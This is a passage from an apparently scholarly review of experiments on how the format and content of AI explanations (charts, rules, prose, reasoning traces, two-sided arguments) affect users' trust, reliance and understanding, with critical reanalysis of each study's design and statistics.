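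Some studies use "format" more loosely. In *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 20 students decided whether to accept a simulated system's advice on medication doses. The four "formats" were a natural-language explanation, a counterfactual, a similar past case and a probability. Average trust ranged from 5.03 for natural language to 5.60 for counterfactuals (*F*(3, 57) = 4.25, *p* = 0.009). This result concerns content at least as much as format, because the explanations gave different information. Users could not work out the probability from the past case, for example, or the past case from the probability. The type of explanation also had less influence on whether students followed the advice than a medical expert's opinion did. They followed 96% of the advice when an expert supported it and 64% when an expert opposed it,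 whereas the rates for the four explanations ranged from 73% to 84%, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.06).

### The same advice as a chart, rules and prose

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a clean comparison. In the study, 213 people recruited online operated a simulated egg-cooking machine. The machine had six settings, such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude, and participants had to find a combination that gave a perfect soft-boiled egg. A system recommended a value for each setting using Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by fitting a model to the results of those already tried. Some of the recommended values were slightly wrong. Participants corrected them with sliders, had up to five attempts at each egg, and learned after each attempt whether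 it was undercooked or overcooked.

All participants first cooked three eggs using only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation of which settings to change. One group of 71 saw the explanation as a bar chart, another as rules and a third as prose. For the ostrich egg, participants in the prose group read that they should leave three settings alone and fine-tune the others within narrow ranges, including a starting temperature between 32 and 34 degrees. The system had recommended 32, and the right value was 34.

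The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% without an explanation to 54% with one. Trust rose from 58.6 to 61.2 on a questionnaire scored from 19 to 95.

| Format | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 | 3.5 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 | 2.6 |
| Prose | 59.3 | 60.9 | 1.6 |

The three formats did not differ detectably in trust (χ²(2) = 2.7, *p* = 0.26), in the share of perfect eggs (*p* = 0.47) or in the number of attempts people needed (*p* = 0.89).

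The rules and the prose carried the same information, because the researchers had the language model GPT-4 rewrite the rules as sentences using a fixed template and then checked the results by hand. Unlike the rules and the prose, the chart also showed how much each setting was likely to affect the result, through the length and direction of its bars. The paper states that all three formats gave the same information on how to tune the machine, but it describes the recommended ranges only for the rules and the prose. If the chart lacked these ranges, its users did as well as the other users without the most useful numbers.

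The trust scores do not rule out a real difference between formats. The chart group had the highest trust at both the start and the end, but the rules group gained the most. With 71 people per format, a comparison of final scores would probably miss any difference smaller than about five points, which is nearly twice the average gain from having an explanation at all.

That average gain is uncertain because the eggs without an explanation always came first. The researchers varied the eggs so that nobody could reuse earlier settings, but people may still have got better at working the machine. They also had more success in the second half, which could have raised their trust even if they ignored the explanations. Random assignment protects the comparison between formats from both problems, but not the comparison between having an explanation and having none.

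Chakraborty and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, but their experiment could hardly have produced any. They looked only at successful eggs, and report that 56% of participants stayed within the recommended ranges while the rest also tried other values. That figure leaves out people who followed an explanation and failed. All the explanations were also truthful, so participants had no bad ones to reject.

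### Explanations that people hardly read

Format seemed to matter much more in another experiment from the same year. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, given their grades, family background and tuition debts. Participants judged 15 students. They first answered alone, and then saw the advice of a system that was right about 11 of the 15. Some got no explanation. The others saw how much each feature had counted towards the advice, shown as coloured highlighting on the table of student data, a bar chart or prose. The analysis covers 283 people, with 63 to 74 in each group.

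When the system disagreed with a participant's first answer, a prose explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the system's answer by 6.5 compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7). The bar chart multiplied them by 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7), and highlighting had no clear effect. The figure for prose applies to people without previous experience of AI, and for those with experience it is about 1.8.

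Spillner and colleagues say the three formats had the same content, but they collected the data in two rounds with different systems. In the first round, which covered highlighting and no explanation, they chose the system's answers in advance and then calculated how well each feature fitted the answer. In the second, which covered the chart and the prose, they used a real model and explained it with SHAP. The two systems were equally accurate but may have made different mistakes. The large ratios therefore come from comparisons with no explanation in which both the format and the system differed. Of the three formats, only the chart and the prose can be properly compared, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

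The next table shows how often people gave up their first answer for the system's.

| Participants | Switched when the system was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, prose | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, prose | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| Everyone, all versions | 48% | 34% |

Prose explanations persuaded inexperienced people almost as often when the system was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people who saw the bar chart switched slightly more often to wrong advice than to right advice. The system made only four mistakes per participant, so these rates are based on few cases, and the researchers did not test whether the rates differed between formats.

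Spillner and colleagues designed the study to test several hypotheses about format, but turned it into an exploratory analysis after they saw how little attention participants had paid. In the second round, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire, 87% missed this instruction. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

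Participants may have read more carefully when they had a reason to. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which the system agreed with the first answer of every participant who saw it. Participants had little use for an explanation of an answer they already believed, and they generally spent only about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that didn't.

It is less clear why prose and charts changed people's minds. Participants spent about four times as long on advice with prose, and about three times as long on advice with a bar chart, as on advice without an explanation. But once the analysis accounted for format, the time people spent on the second decision did not clearly predict whether they switched. Spillner and colleagues mention that when a language model gives a source, they themselves tend to note that it is there without looking at its content.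 Participants could have treated the explanations in a similar way, although the mere presence of a reason would not explain why highlighting had so little effect.

### When a picture shows more than a chart

In an older experiment, reported in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) found a far stronger effect. Thirty-three staff members at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States had to accept or reject a classifier's identifications of leaves from ten species. The classifier was right in 20 of the 27 main trials under each condition. Its explanations were examples from its training data, some from the species it had chosen and some from similar ones.

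Participants saw the leaves either as greyscale photographs or as rose charts, which are circular diagrams of 14 measurements such as elongation. With each kind of picture, the examples appeared in a grid, a tree or a network, or were left out, which made eight conditions. Every participant completed all eight in two sessions a few days apart, and learned after each decision whether the classifier had been right.

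People followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice with photographs. The share of recommendations they handled correctly was close to perfect, and 1.9 standard deviations higher than with rose charts (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.2). Yang and colleagues call this share "appropriate trust", but it measures what people did and is closer to calibrated reliance.

The photographs and the rose charts clearly did not give participants the same information. A person can judge how elongated a leaf is from a photograph, but cannot work out what the leaf looks like from the 14 numbers in a rose chart. The researchers also left out what each measurement meant, to avoid overwhelming people, so participants could see that two leaves differed without knowing in what respect. The leaf that participants had to judge was apparently shown in the same format as the examples. If so, people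 in the rose-chart conditions judged a leaf they could not see, and the experiment varied the evidence about that leaf as well as the explanation.

Photographs therefore let participants verify the answer by comparing the leaf with several labelled leaves, which is often enough to identify the species even with no knowledge of botany. Participants also had a "trust meter", which they could adjust at any time. With photographs, they tended to lower it when the classifier was wrong, before the feedback told them so, whereas with rose charts they did not adjust it until the feedback came. The rose charts were the more faithful display, since they showed the measurements the classifier used, but as Fok and Weld's theory would predict, this did not help people judge its answers.

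The layout mattered less, and changing it also slightly changed the information shown. The grid left out the links between similar leaves, the tree showed some of them, and the network showed more. With photographs, people made almost the same decisions in all three layouts, presumably because they could see for themselves which leaves were alike. With rose charts, they made better decisions with the tree than with the grid.

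### Information that users have to ask for

People can learn different amounts from two explanations that contain the same information. In *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, Anik and Bunt (2024) gave 39 people information about the data behind an AI hiring tool. One group read it as a continuous story, and the other used an interface where they could choose questions and read the answers. The researchers matched the content, reading level and approximate length, and ran several pilots to make sure neither version felt more complete. Everyone then wrote a critique of the tool, and two people scored the critiques for accuracy, breadth and depth.

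People who read the story connected several problems and reasoned about the tool as a whole. People who used the questions wrote narrower, more precise critiques and felt more in control, but they missed problems they had not thought to ask about.

Both groups had access to the same text, but participants with the question interface saw an answer only if they asked for it. Someone who never asked where the data came from, for example, would have had no chance to criticise its origin. The experiment therefore can't show whether the question-and-answer format narrows people's thinking or whether people just read less. Adding a third group that saw all the questions and answers already open on one page would distinguish between these two possibilities. Any comparison between a written explanation and a conversation has the same problem, because people in a conversation get only what they ask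 for.

Anik and Bunt were mainly interested in the critiques, so their results are only indirect evidence about trust. A user who overlooks half of a hiring tool's problems has fewer reasons to distrust it, even if the interface makes them feel well informed.

### Adding words to a chart

Designers can also show a chart and prose together. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) compared six ways of presenting explanations to people judging the credibility of information. According to a summary on a website of the recruitment platform Prolific, combining graphics with text, audio or both improved accuracy, trust and usability compared with a single mode. Such a combination can help because people can use whichever version of the same content they find easier, or because one part contains information that the other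 doesn't.

For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people in August 2026 to look at seven visual explanations, including SHAP plots and heat maps. Participants saw all seven once without text and once beside a text written by a language model that can read images. Some saw the versions with text first, and others saw them second. Each time, they rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model being explained worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

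With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The effect size for trust was *d*<sub>z</sub> = 0.387, the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. That standard deviation was therefore about 0.66 points, more than twice the average gain, so many participants presumably reported no gain or a loss. Trust rose by a similar amount, 0.30 points, in an earlier run in October 2025 with 63 people and an older language model.

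Truss and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain in trust was associated with perceived understanding. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and people whose understanding rose by one point more tended to report 0.682 points more trust. Then:

- gain in trust through perceived understanding = 0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239;
- total gain in trust = 0.255;
- remaining gain = 0.016, which could easily be chance.

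By this calculation, perceived understanding accounted for about 94% of the gain. But the researchers did not vary understanding separately, and participants gave both ratings for the same page on the same scale, so a better overall impression could have raised both. The researchers also did not test what participants had actually understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create only an illusion of understanding.

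The text also added a good deal of information. The researchers instructed the language model to explain how to read each visualisation, give an example or analogy, and include any improvements in accuracy reported in the original studies. The text next to a heat map of a circuit board stated that such heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. This evidence that the system is useful would be a reason for trust in any format. The circuit board scenario was also one of the two in which trust rose most. Testing a text that only restated the visualisation would have shown how much of the gain in trust came from putting it into words.

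Participants spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, even though each text had six parts, and this difference could be due to chance. They may have read the text instead of studying the picture, or skimmed both. The experiment did not ask them to act on the predictions, so it cannot show whether the added trust helped them recognise which predictions were correct.

### Why the results differ

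The three formats in the egg experiment may have been equally easy to use. Participants reported about the same task load with each (χ²(2) = 0.21, *p* = 0.89) and rated their understanding of the recommendations about equally. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the theory of processing fluency, and it does not show that people would trust a system just as much if its explanations were presented as a confusing plot of 20 features.

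The follow rates suggest that photographs of leaves helped people check the answers, whereas prose in the dropout experiment mostly persuaded inexperienced people. Even a well-presented list of the features that counted against a student does not establish whether the student will drop out, while a labelled photograph of the same kind of leaf comes much closer to establishing the species.

The two 2025 experiments also measured different things. Chakraborty and colleagues compared formats using a trust questionnaire, whereas Spillner and colleagues analysed whether people changed their answers. Reported trust and behaviour can diverge, as they did in the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, so the two results may not conflict.

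Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that designers can follow users' preferences, because no format did better than another. They cite earlier work by Szymanski and colleagues suggesting that non-experts favour visual explanations. In the leaf experiment, however, most participants preferred the grid even with rose charts, where the tree led to better decisions. Preference is therefore a safe guide only among formats known to work equally well.

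None of these experiments varied relevance, and participants in the egg experiment had little basis for judging it. Few people have a view on whether a yolk-to-white ratio ought to matter, and Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were unlikely to clash with anyone's expectations. With more familiar features, a clear display could raise trust when the features make sense and lower it when they don't. If each effect were four points and both kinds of explanation were equally common, an experiment that reported only the average would find no effect of format.

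## Experiments that vary content and format together

Researchers have to vary both the format of an explanation and the features it shows to learn whether the effect of format depends on those features. They usually use a factorial design, which tests every combination of the two factors.

The four explanations of the cat photograph make up such a design. Suppose a different group of people sees each one and rates their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100. These average scores are invented:

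| | Highlighted image | Sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and whiskers | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Sofa | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Average** | **50** | **56** | **53** |

Relevant features raise trust by 66 − 40 = 26 points on average, which is the main effect of content. Sentences raise it by 56 − 50 = 6 points, the main effect of format. This 6-point effect is the average of a 12-point gain when the sentence mentions the ears and no gain when it mentions the sofa. The difference between those two effects, 12 − 0 = 12, is the interaction. A researcher who compared formats using only ears would correctly report a benefit of sentences for that content, but the result would not extend to sofas.

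An experiment that doesn't test every combination of content and format can miss the interaction between them. If nobody tested the sentence about the ears, researchers might conclude from the two equal scores for the sofa that format makes no difference. They would then probably guess 60 for the missing score, which is 12 points too low.

Interactions are also hard to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ and *n* people see each explanation, the standard error is σ/√*n* for the main effect of format but 2σ/√*n* for the interaction. With a σ of 20 points, an experiment needs almost 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point interaction. With 20 people per group, the interaction would have to be about 25 points to give the same chance.

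### Why comparing types of explanation mixes the two factors

Many studies compare types of explanation, such as feature-based and example-based ones, each in its customary format. In *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) examined eight software toolkits and found that they usually show feature attributions as charts but rules and counterfactuals as text. If people trust a toolkit's counterfactuals more than its attributions, the reason may be the counterfactuals themselves or just a preference for text over charts.

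In a study by Chen and colleagues, people made better decisions with similar past cases than with feature attributions. The two kinds of explanation gave different information, and they also looked different and took different skills to read. The difference in content seems the more likely cause of the better decisions, but the comparison cannot rule out the difference in format.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's output, and accepted the output more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or with the results alone. A clinical explanation differs from a SHAP display in both the reasons it gives and how it presents them, so a designer cannot tell from this result whether to rewrite the SHAP scores in plainer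 language or replace them.

### Cancer risk as charts and as text

Two studies of QCancer, a regression tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from their symptoms and history, partly separated the effects of content and format. They varied both the method for scoring each feature's importance and the format in which people saw the scores. The researchers first reported the studies in 2024 and revised the paper in August 2025.

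The two methods were SHAP and occlusion. Occlusion resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline value and records how much the predicted risk changes. Suppose a healthy person's risk is 1%, either of two symptoms alone raises it to 5%, and both together raise it to 25%. For a patient with both symptoms, removing either one lowers the risk from 25% to 5%, so occlusion gives each symptom a score of 20 percentage points. SHAP averages each symptom's contribution over the orders in which the symptoms could be added. A symptom adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so each scores 12. The SHAP scores add up to 24 points, the difference between the patient's risk and the healthy person's, whereas the occlusion scores add up to 40.

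Both sets of scores describe the same model accurately, but occlusion estimates how the risk would change if one symptom were absent, while SHAP divides the additional risk among the symptoms. In the researchers' example of an occlusion explanation, difficulty swallowing scored about 31 points, an age of 65 about 29 and indigestion about 22. With the other three features, the total came to 108 points, which cannot be a breakdown of the patient's risk because a risk cannot exceed 100%.

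The participants were 99 members of the public, recruited online, and 69 medical students at British universities. Each saw four fictional patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with one of the occlusion displays.

| | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | All participants | Not tested |
| Occlusion | Half of the participants | The other half |

For each patient, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they would trust it. These ratings concern the explanation, not QCancer itself, and participants did not have to decide whether to refer a patient for tests.

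Participants rated occlusion higher than SHAP for comprehension and trust. But when the researchers separated the formats, only the occlusion text did better than the SHAP chart. They conclude that the advantage came more from a preference for text than from the scoring method.

That is plausible, but the design makes it hard to confirm. The occlusion text differed clearly from the SHAP chart, while the occlusion chart did not, but this does not by itself establish that the text did better than the occlusion chart. No participant saw both occlusion displays, so that comparison also has to be made between different people. And because no group read SHAP scores as text, there is no way to tell whether SHAP would have gained as much from the change of format.

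The researchers left that group out because they thought most people would not understand the averaging behind SHAP and that a simplified description would misrepresent the method. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because the SHAP chart already reduced the method to six scores and a short note on how to read them. A bulleted list could have given the same scores and note.

Participants also had to name the most important feature in each explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

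| | High-risk patient, public | High-risk patient, students | Low-risk patient, public | Low-risk patient, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 80.8% | 92.8% | 45.5% | 69.6% |
| Occlusion chart | 85.1% | 84.4% | 57.4% | 87.5% |
| Occlusion text | 88.5% | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.2% |

For low-risk patients, members of the public did 33 percentage points better with the occlusion text than with the chart of the same scores. Among the medical students, the gap was less than two points. The effect of format therefore seems to depend on the reader and on how hard the chart is to read, even when the scoring method stays the same.

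The low-risk charts were hard to read because they all used the same scale. The SHAP scores were smaller, so the SHAP bars were shorter and harder to tell apart. Even the comparison between the two charts, which should have isolated the scoring method, therefore also varied legibility. If people trusted a SHAP chart less, the reason may have been its tiny bars rather than SHAP itself. Scaling each chart to its own largest bar would have removed this difference, but it would also have made a trivial risk factor look as large as a serious one.

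People who could find the longest bar did not necessarily know what it measured. When the researchers offered four definitions of a feature's percentage, one of them correct, only the medical students' answers about occlusion differed detectably from guessing. One wrong definition was the portion of the risk associated with the feature, which the total of 108 points rules out. The comprehension ratings therefore measure how clear an explanation seemed, and the trust ratings may too. A SHAP waterfall plot would at least show that the scores add up, though Collaris and colleagues caution that the extra information may make the figure less simple.

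### Three techniques, each in two formats

In an experiment completed by the end of 2023, Delaunay tested feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals, each as graphics and as text, and added a control group that saw only the system's predictions. He did this in two domains, which made 14 groups of 20 people. He recruited all 280 participants online.

In one domain, a neural network sorted defendants into four levels of risk of reoffending, using eight features, with 67% accuracy. In the other, a network placed people in one of four categories from underweight to obese, using 15 features such as age, family history and eating habits, with 78% accuracy. For one person whom the second network classified as obese, the three techniques gave explanations of these kinds:

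- The attribution scored the features and picked out five, including family history, snacking between meals and means of transport.
- The rule stated that a family history of obesity, an age between 23 and 26 and no physical activity lead to "obese" with 90% confidence.
- The counterfactual described changes in family history and physical activity that would have turned the prediction into "overweight".

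The graphics showed each feature as a bar on a scale that ran across the four categories. The text listed the features as bullet points with the effect of each. In the rule, for example, the first condition alone gave 50% confidence, the second raised it to 71% and the third to 90%, and the bar lengths showed the same steps. The two formats therefore carried much the same information. However, Delaunay had to invent graphics for rules and counterfactuals, which people normally see as text, and better graphics might have given different results.

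Participants judged four people. For each one, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the network's prediction with any explanation, marked the features they thought the network had used, and then gave a final answer and confidence. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires about trust, understanding and satisfaction.

The explanation technique strongly affected which features people marked. Delaunay calculated precision, the share of marked features that the explanation had presented as important. Technique affected precision in both domains (*F* = 16.24 for reoffending and 31.42 for obesity, both *p* < 0.001), but format did not (*F* = 0.13 and 0.05). In the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 with rules, a little over 0.5 with attributions, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than in the control group.

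Some of this could come from the length of the lists. A participant who ignored the explanation and marked features at random would have an expected precision of 5/15, or 33%, for the attribution above, 20% for the rule and 13% for the counterfactual. Rules did best despite their shorter list, so length cannot explain their advantage over attributions, though it may well explain part of the poor result for counterfactuals. Precision is also an unfair measure for counterfactuals, as Delaunay acknowledges, because a counterfactual is not meant to name every feature the network used. A participant who marked age as well as family history and physical activity may have been right about the network but still lost precision.

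Format mattered more for recall, the share of the explanation's important features that participants marked. In the obesity task, recall was higher with text for attributions and rules, but higher with graphics for counterfactuals (interaction *F* = 4.99, *p* < 0.01). The reoffending task showed no such interaction (*F* = 0.74).

The results for trust were much weaker. This table gives the *F* values, which are typically around 1 when a factor has no effect.

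| Measure | Domain | Technique | Format | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Reoffending | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.23 |
| Trust questionnaire | Obesity | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Change in confidence | Reoffending | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Change in confidence | Obesity | 0.12 | 8.22 (*p* < 0.01) | 0.26 |
| Switched to the system's answer | Reoffending | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Switched to the system's answer | Obesity | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.55 (*p* < 0.05) |

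Two of these 18 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The stronger of the two results was that participants in the obesity task gained more confidence with graphics than with text. This result is less persuasive because nothing similar happened in the reoffending task.

The change in confidence also may not measure trust. Delaunay treats it as self-reported trust in the system, but participants rated confidence in their own predictions. He analysed the cases in which they had first disagreed with the network, on average about 2.4 of the four cases in the obesity task. A participant who found the explanation silly and kept their own answer more confidently than before would count as having gained trust. This probably did not happen often, because gains in confidence correlated with switching to the network's answer (0.49 in the obesity task), but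 the correlation was moderate, so it may have happened sometimes.

Delaunay suggests that people trust graphics more because their apparent complexity gives an impression of greater effort. There is reason to doubt this, since charts did not persuade people in the replications of the cold-remedy experiment, and the QCancer participants preferred text. The opposite results may only reflect different questions, because trusting an explanation differs from feeling surer of one's own answer.

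### More trust with less comprehension?

In the obesity task, the effect of format on switching depended on the type of explanation. People who read rules as text had higher recall than people who saw them as graphics, but were less inclined to switch to the network's answer. For counterfactuals, text led to lower recall and more switching. Delaunay concludes that people tend to trust an explanation more when they understand the model less, and cites earlier work by van der Waa and colleagues, in which rules also led to more comprehension and less trust than examples did.

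If true, this would matter a good deal to designers, but the evidence is thin. Both interactions appeared in only one of the two domains, and Delaunay chose his group sizes to detect medium-to-large effects in a model with two predictors, without allowing for an interaction. By the formula for the cat example, with 20 people per group, an interaction between format and two techniques would have to be at least about 1.25 standard deviations to have a good chance of being detected. Recall is also a rather low standard of understanding, because it measures whether people can pick out the features an explanation has just shown them.

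It is also unclear whether the switching reflects misplaced trust, because the measure does not separate switches to right predictions from those to wrong ones. With only four predictions per person, separate rates would have been very imprecise anyway.

People who saw no explanation and people who saw counterfactuals were among the most likely to switch. Delaunay nevertheless concludes that explanations increased both trust and comprehension, and supports this with his results on comprehension. When asked what was good and bad about the explanation, some people in the control group apparently did not notice that they had never received one, which is another reason to be cautious about questionnaires.

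### What people read into an explanation

Participants who saw counterfactuals marked features that the explanation had not mentioned. An earlier experiment studied this kind of inference directly by distinguishing what an explanation states from what it leaves unspecified. It covered four types of explanation: a description of the model's architecture, a picture of its decision surface (a map of which inputs receive which label), counterfactuals, and feature importance.

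People found feature importance and the decision surface very easy to understand, but were especially likely to misinterpret them, because they drew conclusions that these explanations did not support. For example, someone who reads that income contributed +0.30 to a loan's approval might conclude that a slightly lower income would have led to a refusal, which does not follow from the attribution. People judged their own understanding accurately when the explanation contained the answer, but were overconfident when they had misread the explanation.

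Clarity could therefore raise trust for a bad reason, because people who read too much into an explanation may sincerely report that they understand the system. Ease of processing could mislead them in this way even when the explanation contains no false statement. However, the experiment cannot show whether content or format causes the misreadings, because a picture of a decision surface and a counterfactual differ in both.

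*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes a remedy based on content, in which a designer pairs the main explanation with a second one that corrects likely misconceptions without repeating the first. For example, the designer could accompany the +0.30 with a counterfactual stating how far the applicant's income would have to fall before the application was refused. The paper sets out properties and metrics for choosing such pairs. Whether users would benefit depends partly on whether they read the second explanation, and many participants in the student-dropout experiment hardly read even one explanation.

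### Relevance as an uncontrolled factor

SHAP, occlusion, rules and counterfactuals are kinds of content, and each can use relevant or irrelevant features. A counterfactual, for example, can mention a relevant feature, such as a patient's difficulty swallowing, or an irrelevant one, such as the colour of their coat. The QCancer studies and Delaunay's experiment varied the kind of content but not the relevance of the features, so they do not test whether format has a different effect when the features are irrelevant.

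Relevance may still have varied by accident. In Delaunay's example, the attribution included means of transport, which some people might consider an odd basis for predicting obesity, while the rule and the counterfactual left it out. One participant did not see how age could contribute to a person's health, and another thought that the reoffending network put too much emphasis on previous arrests. A difference between two techniques could therefore come from how sensible their features seemed. Researchers could check this by asking a separate group to rate every feature beforehand, as Nourani and colleagues did with their red boxes.

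Researchers could cross relevance with format properly by extending the biography experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues. They could again use two models that give the same recommendations, one limited to words that bear on the job and the other to words that merely happen to predict it. Each model's influential words would appear either as highlights in the biography or as a list beside it, and all four explanations would be faithful. The list should keep the colours and order of the words so that both formats give the same information. With 200 people per group, as in the original experiment, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.4 standard deviations.

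## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A classifier's explanation starts from a fixed list of features, so researchers can change how the list is presented without changing its contents. A large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, has no such list. It usually answers in prose and includes reasons unprompted.

Suppose someone asks whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Here are three replies that a language model could give:

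- "Yes, because Paris is one of the most visited cities in the world." The reason is true but irrelevant.
- "Yes, because Paris hosted the Games of 1900, 1924 and 2024, and Tokyo only those of 1964 and 2020." The reasons are true and settle the question.
- "No, because both cities have hosted three times, Tokyo in 1940, 1964 and 2021." The reasons would settle the question if they were true, but the 1940 Games never took place.

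When a language model writes the explanation, relevance depends on whether the reasons and sources support the answer. A relevant reason can also be false, whereas the red box marked a sofa that was in the photograph. Format now includes the text's length, fluency and tone, and whether it has citations.

The text also need not describe how the model produced its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which put the Olympic question to people in a think-aloud study, defines an explanation as the details that support an answer, whether or not they helped produce it. Most of these experiments therefore have little to do with faithfulness. They mainly test what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal such as making better decisions.

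### Reasons for right and wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and the responses of a fictional language model called Theta. They had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, so they could control whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when they saw an explanation.

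Longer explanations also increase people's confidence in a model's answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 179 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. They were presented with a long explanation, a short explanation, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", which gave no reasons. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the statements without reasons had about nine. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those without reasons, and most confident in those with long explanations.

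Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version. The researchers found moderate evidence of no real difference between the two.

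A 115-word explanation also contains more reasons than a 34-word one, so length was not the only thing that changed. An expert might have found an error among the additional reasons, but these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do so. In the multiple-choice experiments, which also included people who saw unaltered explanations, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

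In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of generated text. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

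The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. One group of 25 people saw only the answer. Four other groups of 25 saw the answer with either the full trace, a summary of the trace, arguments that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
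|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half of all the answers were wrong, people who guessed would score about 50%.

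In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, which contradicts their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with showing no explanation. They suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. One-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers but also many more right ones, so wrong answers became a smaller share of those accepted. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%, a difference of only about four judgements, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Full reasoning traces did not increase acceptance of wrong answers.

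The experiment therefore supports Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations lead people to accept more right answers, but gives little evidence that they also lead people to accept more wrong ones.

The study also shows how poorly people can judge faithfulness. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they did not describe how R1 reached its answer. Yet participants said that 83.0% of these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces, which R1 wrote before answering. Palod and colleagues caution that even a trace may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

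### Text that exposes its own weak points

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But full traces did about as well when measured by the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which was 21.0 percentage points with traces, 20.8 with two-sided arguments and 6.2 with the answer alone. Two-sided arguments mainly helped people reject wrong answers, while traces helped them accept right ones.

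Whether two-sided arguments or traces are better depends on how often the system is wrong. On 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people would make about 79 mistakes with either. If the system were right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would make about 34 mistakes per 100 answers with two-sided arguments and 28 with traces, but only 10 if they accepted every answer. Two-sided arguments therefore make most sense when the system is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one.

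The advantage of two-sided arguments may also be due to chance. Acceptance of wrong answers was 7.3 percentage points lower with two-sided arguments than with no explanation, but with about 100 judgements per group, each rate has a standard error of about five points.

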